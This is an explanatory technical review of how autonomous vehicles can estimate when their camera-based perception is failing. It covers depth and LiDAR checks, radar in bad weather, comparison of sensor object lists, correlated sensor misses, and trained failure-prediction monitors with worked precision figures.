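If the LiDAR measures 20 metres, any estimate between 16 and 25 metres counts as correct. At 60 metres, the range is 48 to 75 metres. Pixels without a LiDAR measurement are excluded. A second-order polynomial, fitted in advance on labelled images, converts the depth accuracy into a predicted mIoU, as the reconstruction method does with PSNR.

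This calculation does not check the classes themselves. A network that labels a pedestrian as a post can still get a perfect score if it estimates the distance correctly. Klingner and colleagues found that distance accuracy and class accuracy are not highly correlated on clean images, and they conclude that the method relies on both getting worse together when the image is distorted. Like reconstruction, the method is therefore better at recognising distorted frames than at finding the clean frames on which the network performs poorly.

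### Better prediction can cost accuracy

Klingner and colleagues trained the segmentation on Cityscapes and the depth estimation on 28,937 video frames from KITTI. They fitted the curve on 50 other KITTI images and tested it on 150, using the same four types of noise and attacks as the later reconstruction study. The order of training mattered considerably.

| Training order | mIoU on clean images | Correlation | Mean prediction error |
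|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks together | 37.51% | 0.77 | 6.01 points |
| Segmentation, then only the depth decoder | 34.97% | 0.86 | 4.45 points |
| The same, followed by both together | 39.43% | 0.84 | 5.33 points |

Training only the depth decoder in the second stage gives the best prediction of the three but the least accurate segmentation. Klingner and colleagues prefer the combined order, which gives the most accurate segmentation and still gives better prediction than training both tasks together from the start.

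Sharing more of the network has a similar effect. The mean error in estimating accuracy was 7.55 points with two separate networks, 5.33 with a shared encoder, and 4.07 with four decoder layers shared as well. However, sharing the decoder layers also lowered mIoU from 39.43% to 33.94%. For most vehicles, that loss of more than five points outweighs a 1.3-point improvement in the accuracy estimate.

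Averaging over several frames leaves the segmentation unchanged and lowered the error to 3.88 points with three frames and 3.02 with eleven. Klingner and colleagues assume that the frames are ten seconds apart, so that the scenes differ enough for errors to cancel out. With eleven frames, the estimate arrives 50 seconds late, and a car at 130 km/h travels 1.8 kilometres in that time. They consider this delay tolerable for slow changes such as nightfall and recommend the single-frame estimate for faster ones.

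The benefit may also be smaller on motorways. The test averaged over randomly chosen KITTI images rather than real video. When Klingner and colleagues compared this with computer-generated video, they found that motorway frames were too similar, even ten seconds apart, for random images to replace them fairly.

### Depth and reconstruction side by side

Bär and colleagues compared their reconstruction method with the depth method on both datasets. Errors are in mIoU points.

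| Test images | Method | Video used in training | Curve fitted on | Correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Reconstruction | None | Cityscapes | 0.90 | 10.12 |
| Cityscapes (variant) | Depth | Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 0.58 | 12.19 |
| Cityscapes (variant) | Depth | KITTI | Cityscapes | 0.43 | 13.38 |
| KITTI | Reconstruction | None | Cityscapes | 0.73 | 11.62 |
| KITTI | Reconstruction | None | KITTI | 0.73 | 8.00 |
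| KITTI | Depth | Cityscapes | KITTI | 0.54 | 7.81 |
| KITTI | Depth, both tasks together | KITTI | KITTI | 0.77 | 6.01 |
| KITTI | Depth, segmentation first | KITTI | KITTI | 0.86 | 4.45 |

On KITTI, the depth method has a mean error of 4.45 points, compared with 8.00 for the reconstruction method. On Cityscapes, the reconstruction method's error is about two points lower, but the comparison is approximate because the depth results come from a variant of the test set, according to a footnote in the comparison.

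Much of the depth method's lead on KITTI comes from its training data. The reconstruction decoder trained only on Cityscapes images, so the KITTI camera and streets were new to it, whereas the best depth networks trained on KITTI video. A depth network trained on Cityscapes video instead had a mean error of 7.81 points on KITTI, hardly better than reconstruction, and a lower correlation. Bär and colleagues suggest that the shift between datasets explains their weaker result, and these figures support that explanation. The decoder could also have trained on unlabelled KITTI images, but the comparison does not include that case.

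The depth method requires LiDAR, so a car without it can only use reconstruction. In a car that already has LiDAR, the method adds little more than a decoder, and it should help most where reconstruction fails. If mud on the lens hides a cyclist, a LiDAR mounted elsewhere still measures the distance to the cyclist, while the network's depth estimate for the muddy patch would probably be wrong. The vehicle would have to compare distances region by region, because one wrong patch would barely change an average over the whole frame.

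### When fog affects the LiDAR too

All of these tests distorted only the camera image and used the datasets' depth labels in place of readings from a LiDAR that always worked. Real weather affects both sensors. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026), fog, rain and snow weaken the laser light, add false echoes and leave fewer points in the LiDAR point cloud.

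False echoes from droplets near the car make correct distance estimates look wrong, so the vehicle would underestimate its accuracy and slow down unnecessarily. Missing echoes are more dangerous, because the depth measure ignores pixels without a LiDAR value. The following example is invented and assumes 1,000 LiDAR points in clear air.

| | Correct within 30 m | Correct beyond 30 m | Depth accuracy |
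|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 665 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 81.5% |
| Fog, with every echo still returning | 630 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 69% |
| Fog, with no echoes from beyond 30 m | 630 of 700 | No measurements | 90% |

The network's distance estimates have become worse at every range, but the depth accuracy rises from 81.5% to 90% because the hardest points are no longer included in the calculation. The predicted mIoU would normally rise with it. The vehicle could watch for a drop in the number of echoes, but an open field also returns fewer echoes than a street.

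*RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors by their average precision for cars on K-Radar, a dataset of camera, LiDAR and radar recordings in several kinds of weather. The results indicate how far LiDAR can deteriorate.

| Detector | Sensors | Normal weather | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED-S | LiDAR | 74.3% | 45.7% | 36.7% |
| TED-M | Camera and LiDAR | 77.2% | 47.4% | 36.3% |
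| MixedFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 84.5% | 53.3% | 44.9% |
| DPFT | Camera and radar | 55.7% | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| RADE-Net | Radar | 60.7% | 85.4% | 67.6% |

TED-S and TED-M share the same design, except that TED-M adds a camera to the LiDAR. The camera raises the score by 2.9 points in normal weather but lowers it by 0.4 in heavy snow, so it did not compensate for what the LiDAR lost in the snow.

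### What radar adds, and what it cannot confirm

Such weather degrades radar less because its wavelengths are longer. In heavy snow, RADE-Net scores 67.6% from radar alone, well above every detector in the table that relies on LiDAR. It also scores higher in fog than in normal weather. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute such differences to how labelled objects are distributed over weather conditions and distances, so the fog itself does not explain the higher score. Comparing detectors within one kind of weather is therefore more reliable than comparing one detector across several.

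Radar is weak at detecting pedestrians and cyclists. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained RADE-Net on several classes, it reached an average precision of 56.8% for cars, 5.4% for pedestrians and 1.5% for bicycles. People and bicycles reflect little of the signal, and artefacts from larger objects can hide them. They are also rare in the dataset, so better data might raise the scores. At present, a radar like this could confirm a car in fog but would usually fail to detect a person the camera had missed.

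Radar has faults of its own, too. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, cite studies of water and dust on the sensor's surface and of reflections that create ghost objects. They note that researchers have studied radar faults much less than those of cameras and LiDAR. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers and not just by the number of sensors. By that standard radar is a valuable addition for detecting vehicles in snow and a weak one for detecting people. (Tesla has removed it from its cars.)

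Even LiDAR and radar together lose accuracy in severe weather, and adding a camera can reduce accuracy further. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) tested this on K-Radar with L4DR, a detector that combines LiDAR and radar. L4DR scored 77.0% when the camera image was clear and 59.0% in scenes where snow, rain or fog covered the whole image. Adding a camera and retraining the network raised the score to 81.5% in the clear scenes but lowered it to 55.6% in the covered ones. In the covered scenes, adding the camera also lowered the score of another detector, 3D-LRF, from 38.8% to 25.4%.

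Park and colleagues then added an estimate of the camera's reliability. A small network rates each part of the image from 0 to 1, and the detector reduces the influence of parts with low ratings. The network's training starts from rough labels that mark whole images as clear or fully covered. The system uses these labels to learn how well camera features match the LiDAR and radar features at the same place, and this match is the target for the ratings. L4DR's score in fully covered scenes returned to 59.0%, the same as without a camera. In partly covered scenes, it scored 82.1%, compared with 78.4% without a camera.

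The reliability ratings needed their own training target. When the network learned them only from its success at detecting cars, the overall score fell from 78.6% to 76.4%, which was lower than with no ratings at all. The method rates only the camera, and Park and colleagues leave estimates for LiDAR and radar to future work.

### Comparing the sensors' object lists

Combining the sensors inside one network has a drawback for confidence awareness. As Possenti and colleagues point out, such fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. The alternative is to let each sensor's perception produce its own result and compare the results. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a monitor of this kind:

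1. Several perception models, based on different sensors, each produce a list of objects with their class, position and orientation.
2. The monitor calculates a "Safe Zone" around the vehicle from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions.
3. It ignores all objects outside the zone and compares the rest by class, distance and size.
4. If the differences exceed thresholds from a hazard analysis, it raises a safety flag.
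5. A component called the voter excludes the inconsistent model's output before the system combines the remaining lists, and the vehicle records the data for later training.

The zone is meant to limit unnecessary alarms. Sensors differ in range and field of view, so their complete object lists would rarely match, and most mismatches would involve objects far from the vehicle's path.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3, using one model for the camera and one for the LiDAR. They put a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the test vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR model registered a few points and assigned no vehicle class. When the box entered the zone, the monitor raised the flag and the test vehicle made an emergency stop.

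Stopping was sensible because there was a box on the road, although neither model had identified it. But the design requires a majority of the models to confirm each object, and two models that disagree have no majority. The monitor could detect the conflict but not decide by vote which result to exclude.

A separate monitor in the same system checks the camera image for objects unlike those in the training data. It triggered an emergency stop for a person lying on the road. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the perception model on the recorded scene, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. In the full design, such an alarm would switch the vehicle to a simpler, non-AI method that groups LiDAR points and fits geometric shapes to them. The tests did not include this switch. They were demonstrations of individual scenes, with no missed-alarm or false-alarm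 rates.

Majority voting has another weakness in bad weather. If a camera and a LiDAR both miss a stopped car in heavy snow and only the radar detects it, the voter would exclude the radar model, even though it is right, because the other two models show a clear road. Braking whenever any sensor detects an obstacle would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

### How often a comparison reveals a miss

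In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) report some of the figures missing from the car-park test, though for a different system. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. An object counted as found if a detected box overlapped its labelled box enough when viewed from above. The rates below are calculated from their counts.

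| Distance | Camera misses | Share of these that LiDAR finds | Both miss | Both would miss if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 72% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 54% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 43% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 24% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 42% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Within 10 metres, a comparison with the LiDAR could reveal 72% of the objects that the camera missed. Beyond 50 metres it could reveal only 24%, so the check is weakest at the distances where a fast car most needs it. The two detectors also disagree about 24% of the objects within 10 metres. A monitor that raised an alarm at each disagreement would do so almost constantly, so it would have to wait until a disagreement had lasted for several frames, which would delay the warning.

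These rates probably exaggerate the problem for a real vehicle, because they include partly hidden objects and objects on all sides of the car, and because a slightly misplaced box can count as a miss. Cao and colleagues also stress that the figures depend on which two detectors are paired. But in every distance band, both detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent.

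### What agreement proves

Suppose that a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of the pedestrians in the vehicle's path. If their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, and p is the miss rate of each sensor, the rate is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For 10,000 pedestrians this gives:

| Correlation of the errors | Missed by both | Missed by exactly one |
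|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 198 |
| 0.16 | 17 | 166 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 79 |

Disagreements between the sensors become rarer as the correlation between their errors rises. At a correlation of 0.60, the number of pedestrians missed by both sensors would be 60 times as high as with independent errors, but a monitor would report fewer than half as many conflicts. An engineer might mistake this drop in conflicts for a sign of a better system.

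Experiments give some support to both of the higher correlations. The figures of Cao and colleagues imply 0.16 for objects within 10 metres and 0.40 for all objects. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found correlations close to 0.60 between networks with different training data and designs, though these networks classified small academic images, not traffic scenes. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to stand in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not remove it.

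*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) is more optimistic. It accepts that fog, rain and snow affect both camera and LiDAR, but argues that they make the camera miss real objects and the LiDAR report objects that are not there. If engineers count these two kinds of mistake separately, the errors may be roughly independent, which is a good reason to do so. But LiDAR also misses objects when echoes fail to return, and the nuScenes figures count only misses and still show a dependence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example unrelated to weather. Radar and LiDAR software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it at once. Using sensors that work on different principles reduces such common causes but cannot always eliminate them.

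Testing would require far less data if the two sensors' misses were independent. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of pedestrians are missed by both sensors, a tester could then show that each sensor misses fewer than 1%. By the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, that takes about 370 pedestrians per sensor, with no misses. Without assuming independence, the tester has to measure the joint misses directly, which takes about 30,000 pedestrians, each detected by at least one sensor.

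## Monitors trained to recognise perception failures

Reconstruction error and distance error are indirect signs of poor perception, useful only as long as they correlate with the perception network's accuracy. A more direct method is to collect frames on which that network failed and train a second network, the monitor, to recognise such frames. The monitor can be very small and needs no LiDAR measurements for comparison. But it learns from past failures, and a new kind of distortion may cause failures that look different.

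### The general recipe

Most of these monitors watch object detectors. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, describe the procedure in four stages:

1. Split the labelled driving images into three parts and train the detector on the largest, which holds 60% of them. Then freeze the detector.
2. Run the detector on the other two parts and compare its output with the ground truth. Mark each frame "error" or "no error", and store the mark together with information from inside the detector.
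3. Train the monitor on one of these two parts to predict the mark from the stored information.
4. Test the monitor on the other part.

The monitor should learn from images the detector did not train on, because detectors make unusually few mistakes on their own training images. In the vehicle, the monitor receives the same kind of information about the current frame and estimates the probability that the detector has failed.

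The stored information usually comes from the detector's activations. A detector processes an image in successive layers, and each layer produces a stack of grids. Each grid shows how strongly the layer responds to one learned pattern at each place in the image. Early layers respond to fine detail such as edges, and later ones to larger, more abstract patterns. *Per Frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection* (2021), an early paper in this line of work, reduces each grid of the last layer to its mean, maximum and standard deviation and passes these numbers to a small network. The paper assumes a fixed detector in a previously unknown environment, which is also a car's situation on the road.

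A monitor's missed-alarm rate is the share of failures it misses, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good frames it flags. Both depend on the alarm threshold. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen good frame. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

### What counts as a failure

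The mark in stage 2 determines what the monitor learns. In their camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues used two classes, vehicles and people, and marked a frame as an error if its mean average precision (mAP) was below 50%. Suppose a frame shows ten vehicles and one pedestrian, and the detector finds all the vehicles but not the pedestrian. Its average precision is 100% for vehicles and 0% for people, so the mAP is exactly 50% and the frame counts as "no error". If the detector finds the pedestrian but only six of the vehicles, the mAP is about 80%, and the frame also counts as "no error".

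Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues dropped this label for the same reason in a second paper, *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They instead marked a frame as an error if the detector missed any object. Keser and Knoll later did the same for cameras.

The stricter label is safer but cruder, because a parked car far behind the vehicle counts as much as a cyclist in front of it. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, therefore count only road users in a corridor 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. With this definition, 15.25% of their test frames contain a miss. The label is also reliable only if the ground truth is complete. In some of the "false alarms" that Keser and Knoll show, the detector had correctly found a bicycle or distant vehicles that the annotators had left out.

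A small change in the definition of failure can make failures common instead of rare. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) raised the permitted position error for a network that draws lane maps from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, and the failure rate fell from 80.4% to 13.8%. The AUROC of their monitor stayed between 0.70 and 0.78 throughout. At the 0.3-metre limit, a monitor that always raised an alarm would be right about 80% of the time. A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate.

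### From the last layer to several layers

Early monitors used only the detector's last layer. Yatbaz and colleagues tried to clean up that layer's activations for their camera monitor by setting the weakest ones to zero. *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz et al., 2023) had reported that this idea reduced missed errors by 14% on BDD100K.

AUROC can be a poor guide to a monitor's missed-alarm rate. On BDD100K, removing the weakest 75% of activations gave an AUROC of 0.810 and a missed-alarm rate of 11%. Removing 85% gave almost the same AUROC, 0.807, but the monitor missed 35% of the failures. On KITTI, the version with the highest AUROC for one detector, 0.841, missed 49% of the failures.

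For LiDAR detectors, earlier layers were more informative than the last one. On the nuScenes dataset, Yatbaz and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.933 with a middle layer and 0.892 with the last. They had suspected that the last layer no longer holds enough detail about distant objects, which have only a few points in a mostly empty LiDAR point cloud.

Keser and Knoll's Layer Feature Attention, published in June 2026, lets the monitor learn which layers of a camera detector to use:

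1. The frozen detector processes the image, and the monitor takes the activations from four layers.
2. It averages each grid over the whole image, which leaves one list of numbers per layer, with 256 entries for the first layer and 2,048 for the last.
3. It converts the four lists to the same length.
4. An attention block calculates how much weight each layer should get and combines the lists accordingly.
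5. A small final network turns the combined list into a verdict on the frame, "error" or "no error".

The monitor has 1.8 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the earlier monitors it replaces, and runs in less than a millisecond. The table compares it with a monitor that uses only the last layer. The monitored detectors are DETR and Faster R-CNN.

| Dataset | Detector | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, four layers | Missed alarms, last layer | Missed alarms, four layers |
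|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 0.8908 | 0.9118 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.7932 | 0.8422 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.7744 | 0.8045 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.6973 | 0.7161 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

The four-layer monitor has the higher AUROC in every row. Much of the gain comes from the additional layers. With Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a version that averages the four layers reaches an AUROC of 0.820. Attention adds 0.022 and lowers the missed-alarm rate from 28% to 20%.

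With DETR on KITTI, the new monitor misses more than three times as many failures as the old one at the chosen thresholds. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the small number of error frames, since DETR is very accurate on KITTI. However, their missed-alarm rates and F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of failures found, together imply that most of the frames were errors.

The learned weights differ between the datasets. On KITTI the second layer gets half the weight, and on BDD100K the third gets 67%. Keser and Knoll suggest that abstract features are more dependable in BDD100K's more varied weather and light. If so, a monitor that learned its weights in one set of conditions may rely on the wrong layers in another.

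### How much better than a constant alarm?

A missed-alarm rate of 3.1% with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K is not enough to show that a monitor works well, because a monitor that flags every frame would miss nothing. It is more useful to compare how often each monitor is right.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, here the share of failures that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

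With R = 1 − 0.031 = 0.969 and the reported F1 of 0.8052,

P = F1 × R / (2 × R − F1) = 0.780 / 1.133 ≈ 0.69

So about 69% of the alarms are right. An alarm that always sounds would be right as often as a frame contains a missed object. Keser and Knoll do not report the share of such frames, but their figures show that it cannot exceed about 70%. Above that, the monitor would have to flag more good frames than there are. The AUROC makes a share far below 55% unlikely. The table shows what the published figures imply for shares within this range.

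| Frames with a missed object (precision of a constant alarm) | Precision of the monitor | Good frames it flags | Good frames it passes, per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 69% | 54% | 209 |
| 60% | 69% | 66% | 137 |
| 65% | 69% | 81% | 65 |
| 69% | 69% | 97% | 8 |

In the best case, the monitor is clearly better than a constant alarm but still flags more than half of the good frames. In the worst case, it is practically a constant alarm. If more than about 67% of the frames contain a miss, a constant alarm would have the higher F1. A different threshold would change the balance, but the room for improvement is limited because, with an AUROC of 0.7161, the monitor rates the good frame as the more likely failure in more than a quarter of random pairs of a good frame and a failure.

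The share of failures is known for TRIM, the LiDAR monitor that counts only misses in the corridor ahead. TRIM summarises each grid of activations with five statistics and uses four successive frames, which cover 1.5 seconds. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The first two columns below are Yatbaz and colleagues' results, and the other two are calculated from those results and the share of failures, 918 of 6,019 frames.

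| Failures flagged | Good frames flagged | Alarms that are right | Failures among frames without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% | 10.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% | 3.6% |

About 15.25% of frames contain a missed object, and at the strictest of these settings an alarm hardly changes that probability. The absence of an alarm is more informative because it lowers the probability to 3.6%, but it occurs in only a fifth of all frames. When set to flag 99% of failures, every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tried also flagged more than 90% of the good frames. They therefore present TRIM as one source of evidence among several and advise against using it as an alarm by itself.

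The AUROC of 0.704 is far below the 0.933 from 2024, although both monitors are for the same type of detector and were tested on the same dataset. The 2024 monitor used complete activation grids and counted missed objects all around the vehicle. In the 2024 comparison, a monitor that used only summary statistics reached 0.732, so most of the difference probably comes from discarding the spatial layout. When Yatbaz and colleagues used a low maximum confidence from the detector itself as the warning sign, the AUROC fell to 0.436, below chance. They think this is because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains at least one object the detector detects with high confidence.

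### Does a monitor need to look inside the network?

All these monitors are based on the assumption that activations contain information missing from the output. Advani and colleagues tested this assumption on two driving networks in September 2026. LaneSegNet maps the surrounding lanes from camera images, and a frame counts as a failure if the lanes it has matched to real ones are off by more than 0.5 metres on average. VAD plans the vehicle's path for the next three seconds, and a plan counts as a failure if it deviates from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average.

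For each network, one monitor was trained on internal features, one on information available outside the network, and one on both. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was the predicted lanes. For VAD, it was the planned path, the vehicle's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left".

| AUROC | Internal features | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map (LaneSegNet) | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
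| Path planning (VAD) | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |

The monitors without internal access did better in both cases, and adding the internal features brought no statistically clear gain. For the lane map, AUROC changed by −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008).

The planning result has an obvious weakness, because the failure label is calculated from the same path that the monitor receives as input. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on information the outside monitor has no access to. For plans that touch the edge of the road, the outside monitor reached 0.818, compared with 0.780 for a monitor using internal features and 0.802 for one using both. For plans that pass within a metre of another road user, neither type of monitor did well (0.703 and 0.705).

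They also found that a monitor can score well without recognising failures. When failure was defined as a heading error of more than 10 degrees, the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795. Such failures are much more common in turns than on straight roads, so a monitor can score well just by detecting that the car is turning. On sharp turns alone, every monitor performed close to chance. Something similar could happen with bad weather or darkness. A monitor tested on a mixture of day and night images might score well by detecting darkness, without being able to tell which night frames contain a missed pedestrian.

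Advani and colleagues did not set out to test distorted inputs, and it is unclear whether access to the network's internal activations would help a monitor there. It would help if a noisy image produced abnormal activations while the predicted lanes still looked plausible. But if the noise shifted the activations so far from the training data that the monitor misread them, the simpler outside information would be the better choice. The lane test also leaves out lanes that the network missed entirely, so it provides little evidence about missed pedestrians.

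The audit does establish a standard of proof. A developer who claims that internal features are necessary should show that they improve a good monitor that lacks them, on the inputs that matter. Layer Feature Attention has not clearly met this standard. Keser and Knoll's closest comparison to such a monitor is a baseline called SF, which reached 0.7006 on BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, only 0.016 below their own method. They describe SF as using the detector's confidence scores, but Yatbaz and colleagues use the same abbreviation for statistics of internal activations, so it is unclear whether SF actually lacks internal features.

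### Rules that people can read

All of these monitors output only a probability, so an engineer cannot tell why a frame was flagged. In 2025, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss built a monitor that uses readable rules instead.

Its inputs describe the conditions: weather, type of road, time of day, and measures of the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. During training, the monitor groups similar conditions around a typical example, or prototype. Each group has a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this prototype, the detector is unreliable". The rules are fuzzy, which means that they apply to a degree between 0 and 1:

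degree = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

An image has a degree of 1 if its conditions match the prototype exactly, and 0.5 if its distance from the prototype equals the group's typical spread.

Training on BDD100K with the YOLOv5 detector produced ten rules. Eight described conditions in which the detector was reliable. The other two described unreliable groups, which were very dark images of city streets on clear nights and certain images of city streets under overcast skies by day. Salvi and colleagues translated the rules into a formal description of the operational design domain that excluded these two groups. A safety engineer can read, question and correct such a description, but can hardly do the same with 1.8 million parameters.

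However, the monitor was almost useless as an alarm on the road. The detector still missed an object in roughly 40% of frames within the permitted conditions.

The fuzzy monitor flagged about 4% of these frames, along with 2.5% of the good frames. A monitor that flagged frames at random caught about half of the errors but raised far more false alarms. A narrower test counted only failures to detect a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about 11 frames, and the fuzzy monitor flagged none of them.

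Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the exclusions, which had already removed the worst conditions. But 40% of the remaining frames still contained errors, which left plenty of room for improvement. A more likely explanation is that general conditions do not determine whether a detector misses a particular car. The paper's conclusion that the monitor improves safety more than its competitors rests mainly on its few false alarms. The test also took weather, road type and time of day from the dataset's annotations, whereas a vehicle would have to recognise them itself. The rules are useful for deciding before release where a system may drive, but much less useful for judging a single frame.

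### When a driving model changes its explanation

Some recent driving models produce their own explanations. Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model, takes camera images and outputs a planned path and a short written reason, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined whether a change in the reason can serve as a warning.

The model planned a path and gave a written reason for each of 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean images and then with eight distortions, which were darkness, excessive brightness, light fog, heavy fog and four strengths of noise. The planned path deviated from the clean one by an average of 4.1 metres when the written reason stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as much, when at least one word changed. These figures are the square root of the summed squared shifts at 64 points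 along the path. Dividing them by √64 = 8 gives typical shifts of about 0.5 and 2.7 metres per point.

Treating any change of wording as an alarm, and any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe, gave these results:

| Distortion | AUROC | Unsafe paths flagged | Other paths flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 0.873 | 79% | 4% |
| Light fog | 0.864 | 77% | 4% |
| Darkness | 0.754 | 64% | 13% |
| Heavy fog | 0.749 | 60% | 10% |
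| Severe noise | 0.681 | 63% | 27% |

The warning is weakest under severe noise, when the vehicle needs it most. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that the text-generating part of the model defaults to common phrases in these conditions, while the planned path depends more directly on the damaged image. The text can then describe the lane ahead as clear, in wording as confident as it would be for a clean image.

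"Unsafe" is also an imprecise label here. The 5-metre limit, which corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point, applies to the distance from the path planned on the clean image, and that path may not be the correct one.

This test is hard to use in a vehicle mainly because it needs a clean copy of every image, which is not available in fog. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the reasons the model gives for successive frames, or training a small monitor on the collected examples, but they have tested neither. The model also took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor. A car at 130 km/h travels 290 to 540 metres in that time.

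### Can a monitor fail together with the network it watches?

A common objection to trained monitors is that they are neural networks too, so they may fail on the same inputs as the detector. If fog turns a pedestrian into a grey patch unlike anything in the training data, the detector misses the pedestrian, and the monitor may miss the error because it receives activations unlike any it has learned to interpret.

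Monitors may still work despite this objection, because noticing that something is wrong is easier than finding a pedestrian. Designers can also build a monitor to warn by default. But its accuracy on familiar images is no evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and the available tests show a considerable drop.

The most informative test is in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026). Its monitor looks for people the detector has missed by comparing two descriptions of the same image. One comes from the detector's activations, the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. The monitor is trained to make the descriptions similar when the detector has found everyone and different when it has missed someone. Each description is a list of 64 numbers, and two random lists of that length almost never agree closely, so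 an unfamiliar image that scrambles either description should trigger a warning.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor on everyday photographs, then tested it on similar photographs and on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches, paintings, and scenes in rain, snow or fog. Its AUROC was 0.929 on the photographs similar to its training data and averaged 0.803 on the unfamiliar images.

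The effect on missed people was larger than these numbers suggest. On familiar photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the images that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, so the share of missed people fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather, using the same alarm threshold, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, and the share missed fell from 33.9% to 28.6%. The monitor thus removed more than half of the misses in familiar conditions and about a sixth in bad weather. (The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images as well, which its own results contradict.)

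Methods that only measure how unusual an image is, unlike the trained monitor, did better on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. On familiar photographs they were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.525 to 0.543, because a detector's ordinary mistakes are not concentrated in unusual images. On unfamiliar images the best of them reached 0.689, and on sketches one of them selected images better than the trained monitor did. A vehicle might therefore benefit from combining a trained monitor for ordinary mistakes with a novelty alarm for conditions in which the monitor is unreliable. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test this combination, and their method already requires running a second large network, whose delay they did not measure.

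Keser et al. (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, used a different type of monitor, which checks detections through concepts that people can understand. The basic version also failed when natural disturbances altered the images. Filters that made the monitor less sensitive to colour improved it substantially, but for some errors it still needed a few labelled examples from the new conditions.

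Collecting examples of failures in new conditions is one of the more promising remedies, and it does not always require people to label the data. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a system that finds a detector's mistakes in unlabelled video by checking whether its detections are consistent over time. If a detector reports a car in one frame and again a moment later, but not in between, it probably missed the car in the middle frame. The researchers also mapped the mistakes and found that several junctions had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. The method cannot detect failures where the detector never finds an object.

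Developers can also create distorted training images artificially, as they do for the detector, which gives the monitor many more failures to learn from. According to *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the accuracy of four modern detectors fell steadily as artificial distortions grew stronger, but the size of the loss depended on the type of distortion. A monitor that has learned how blur affects a detector may therefore misjudge the effect of noise.

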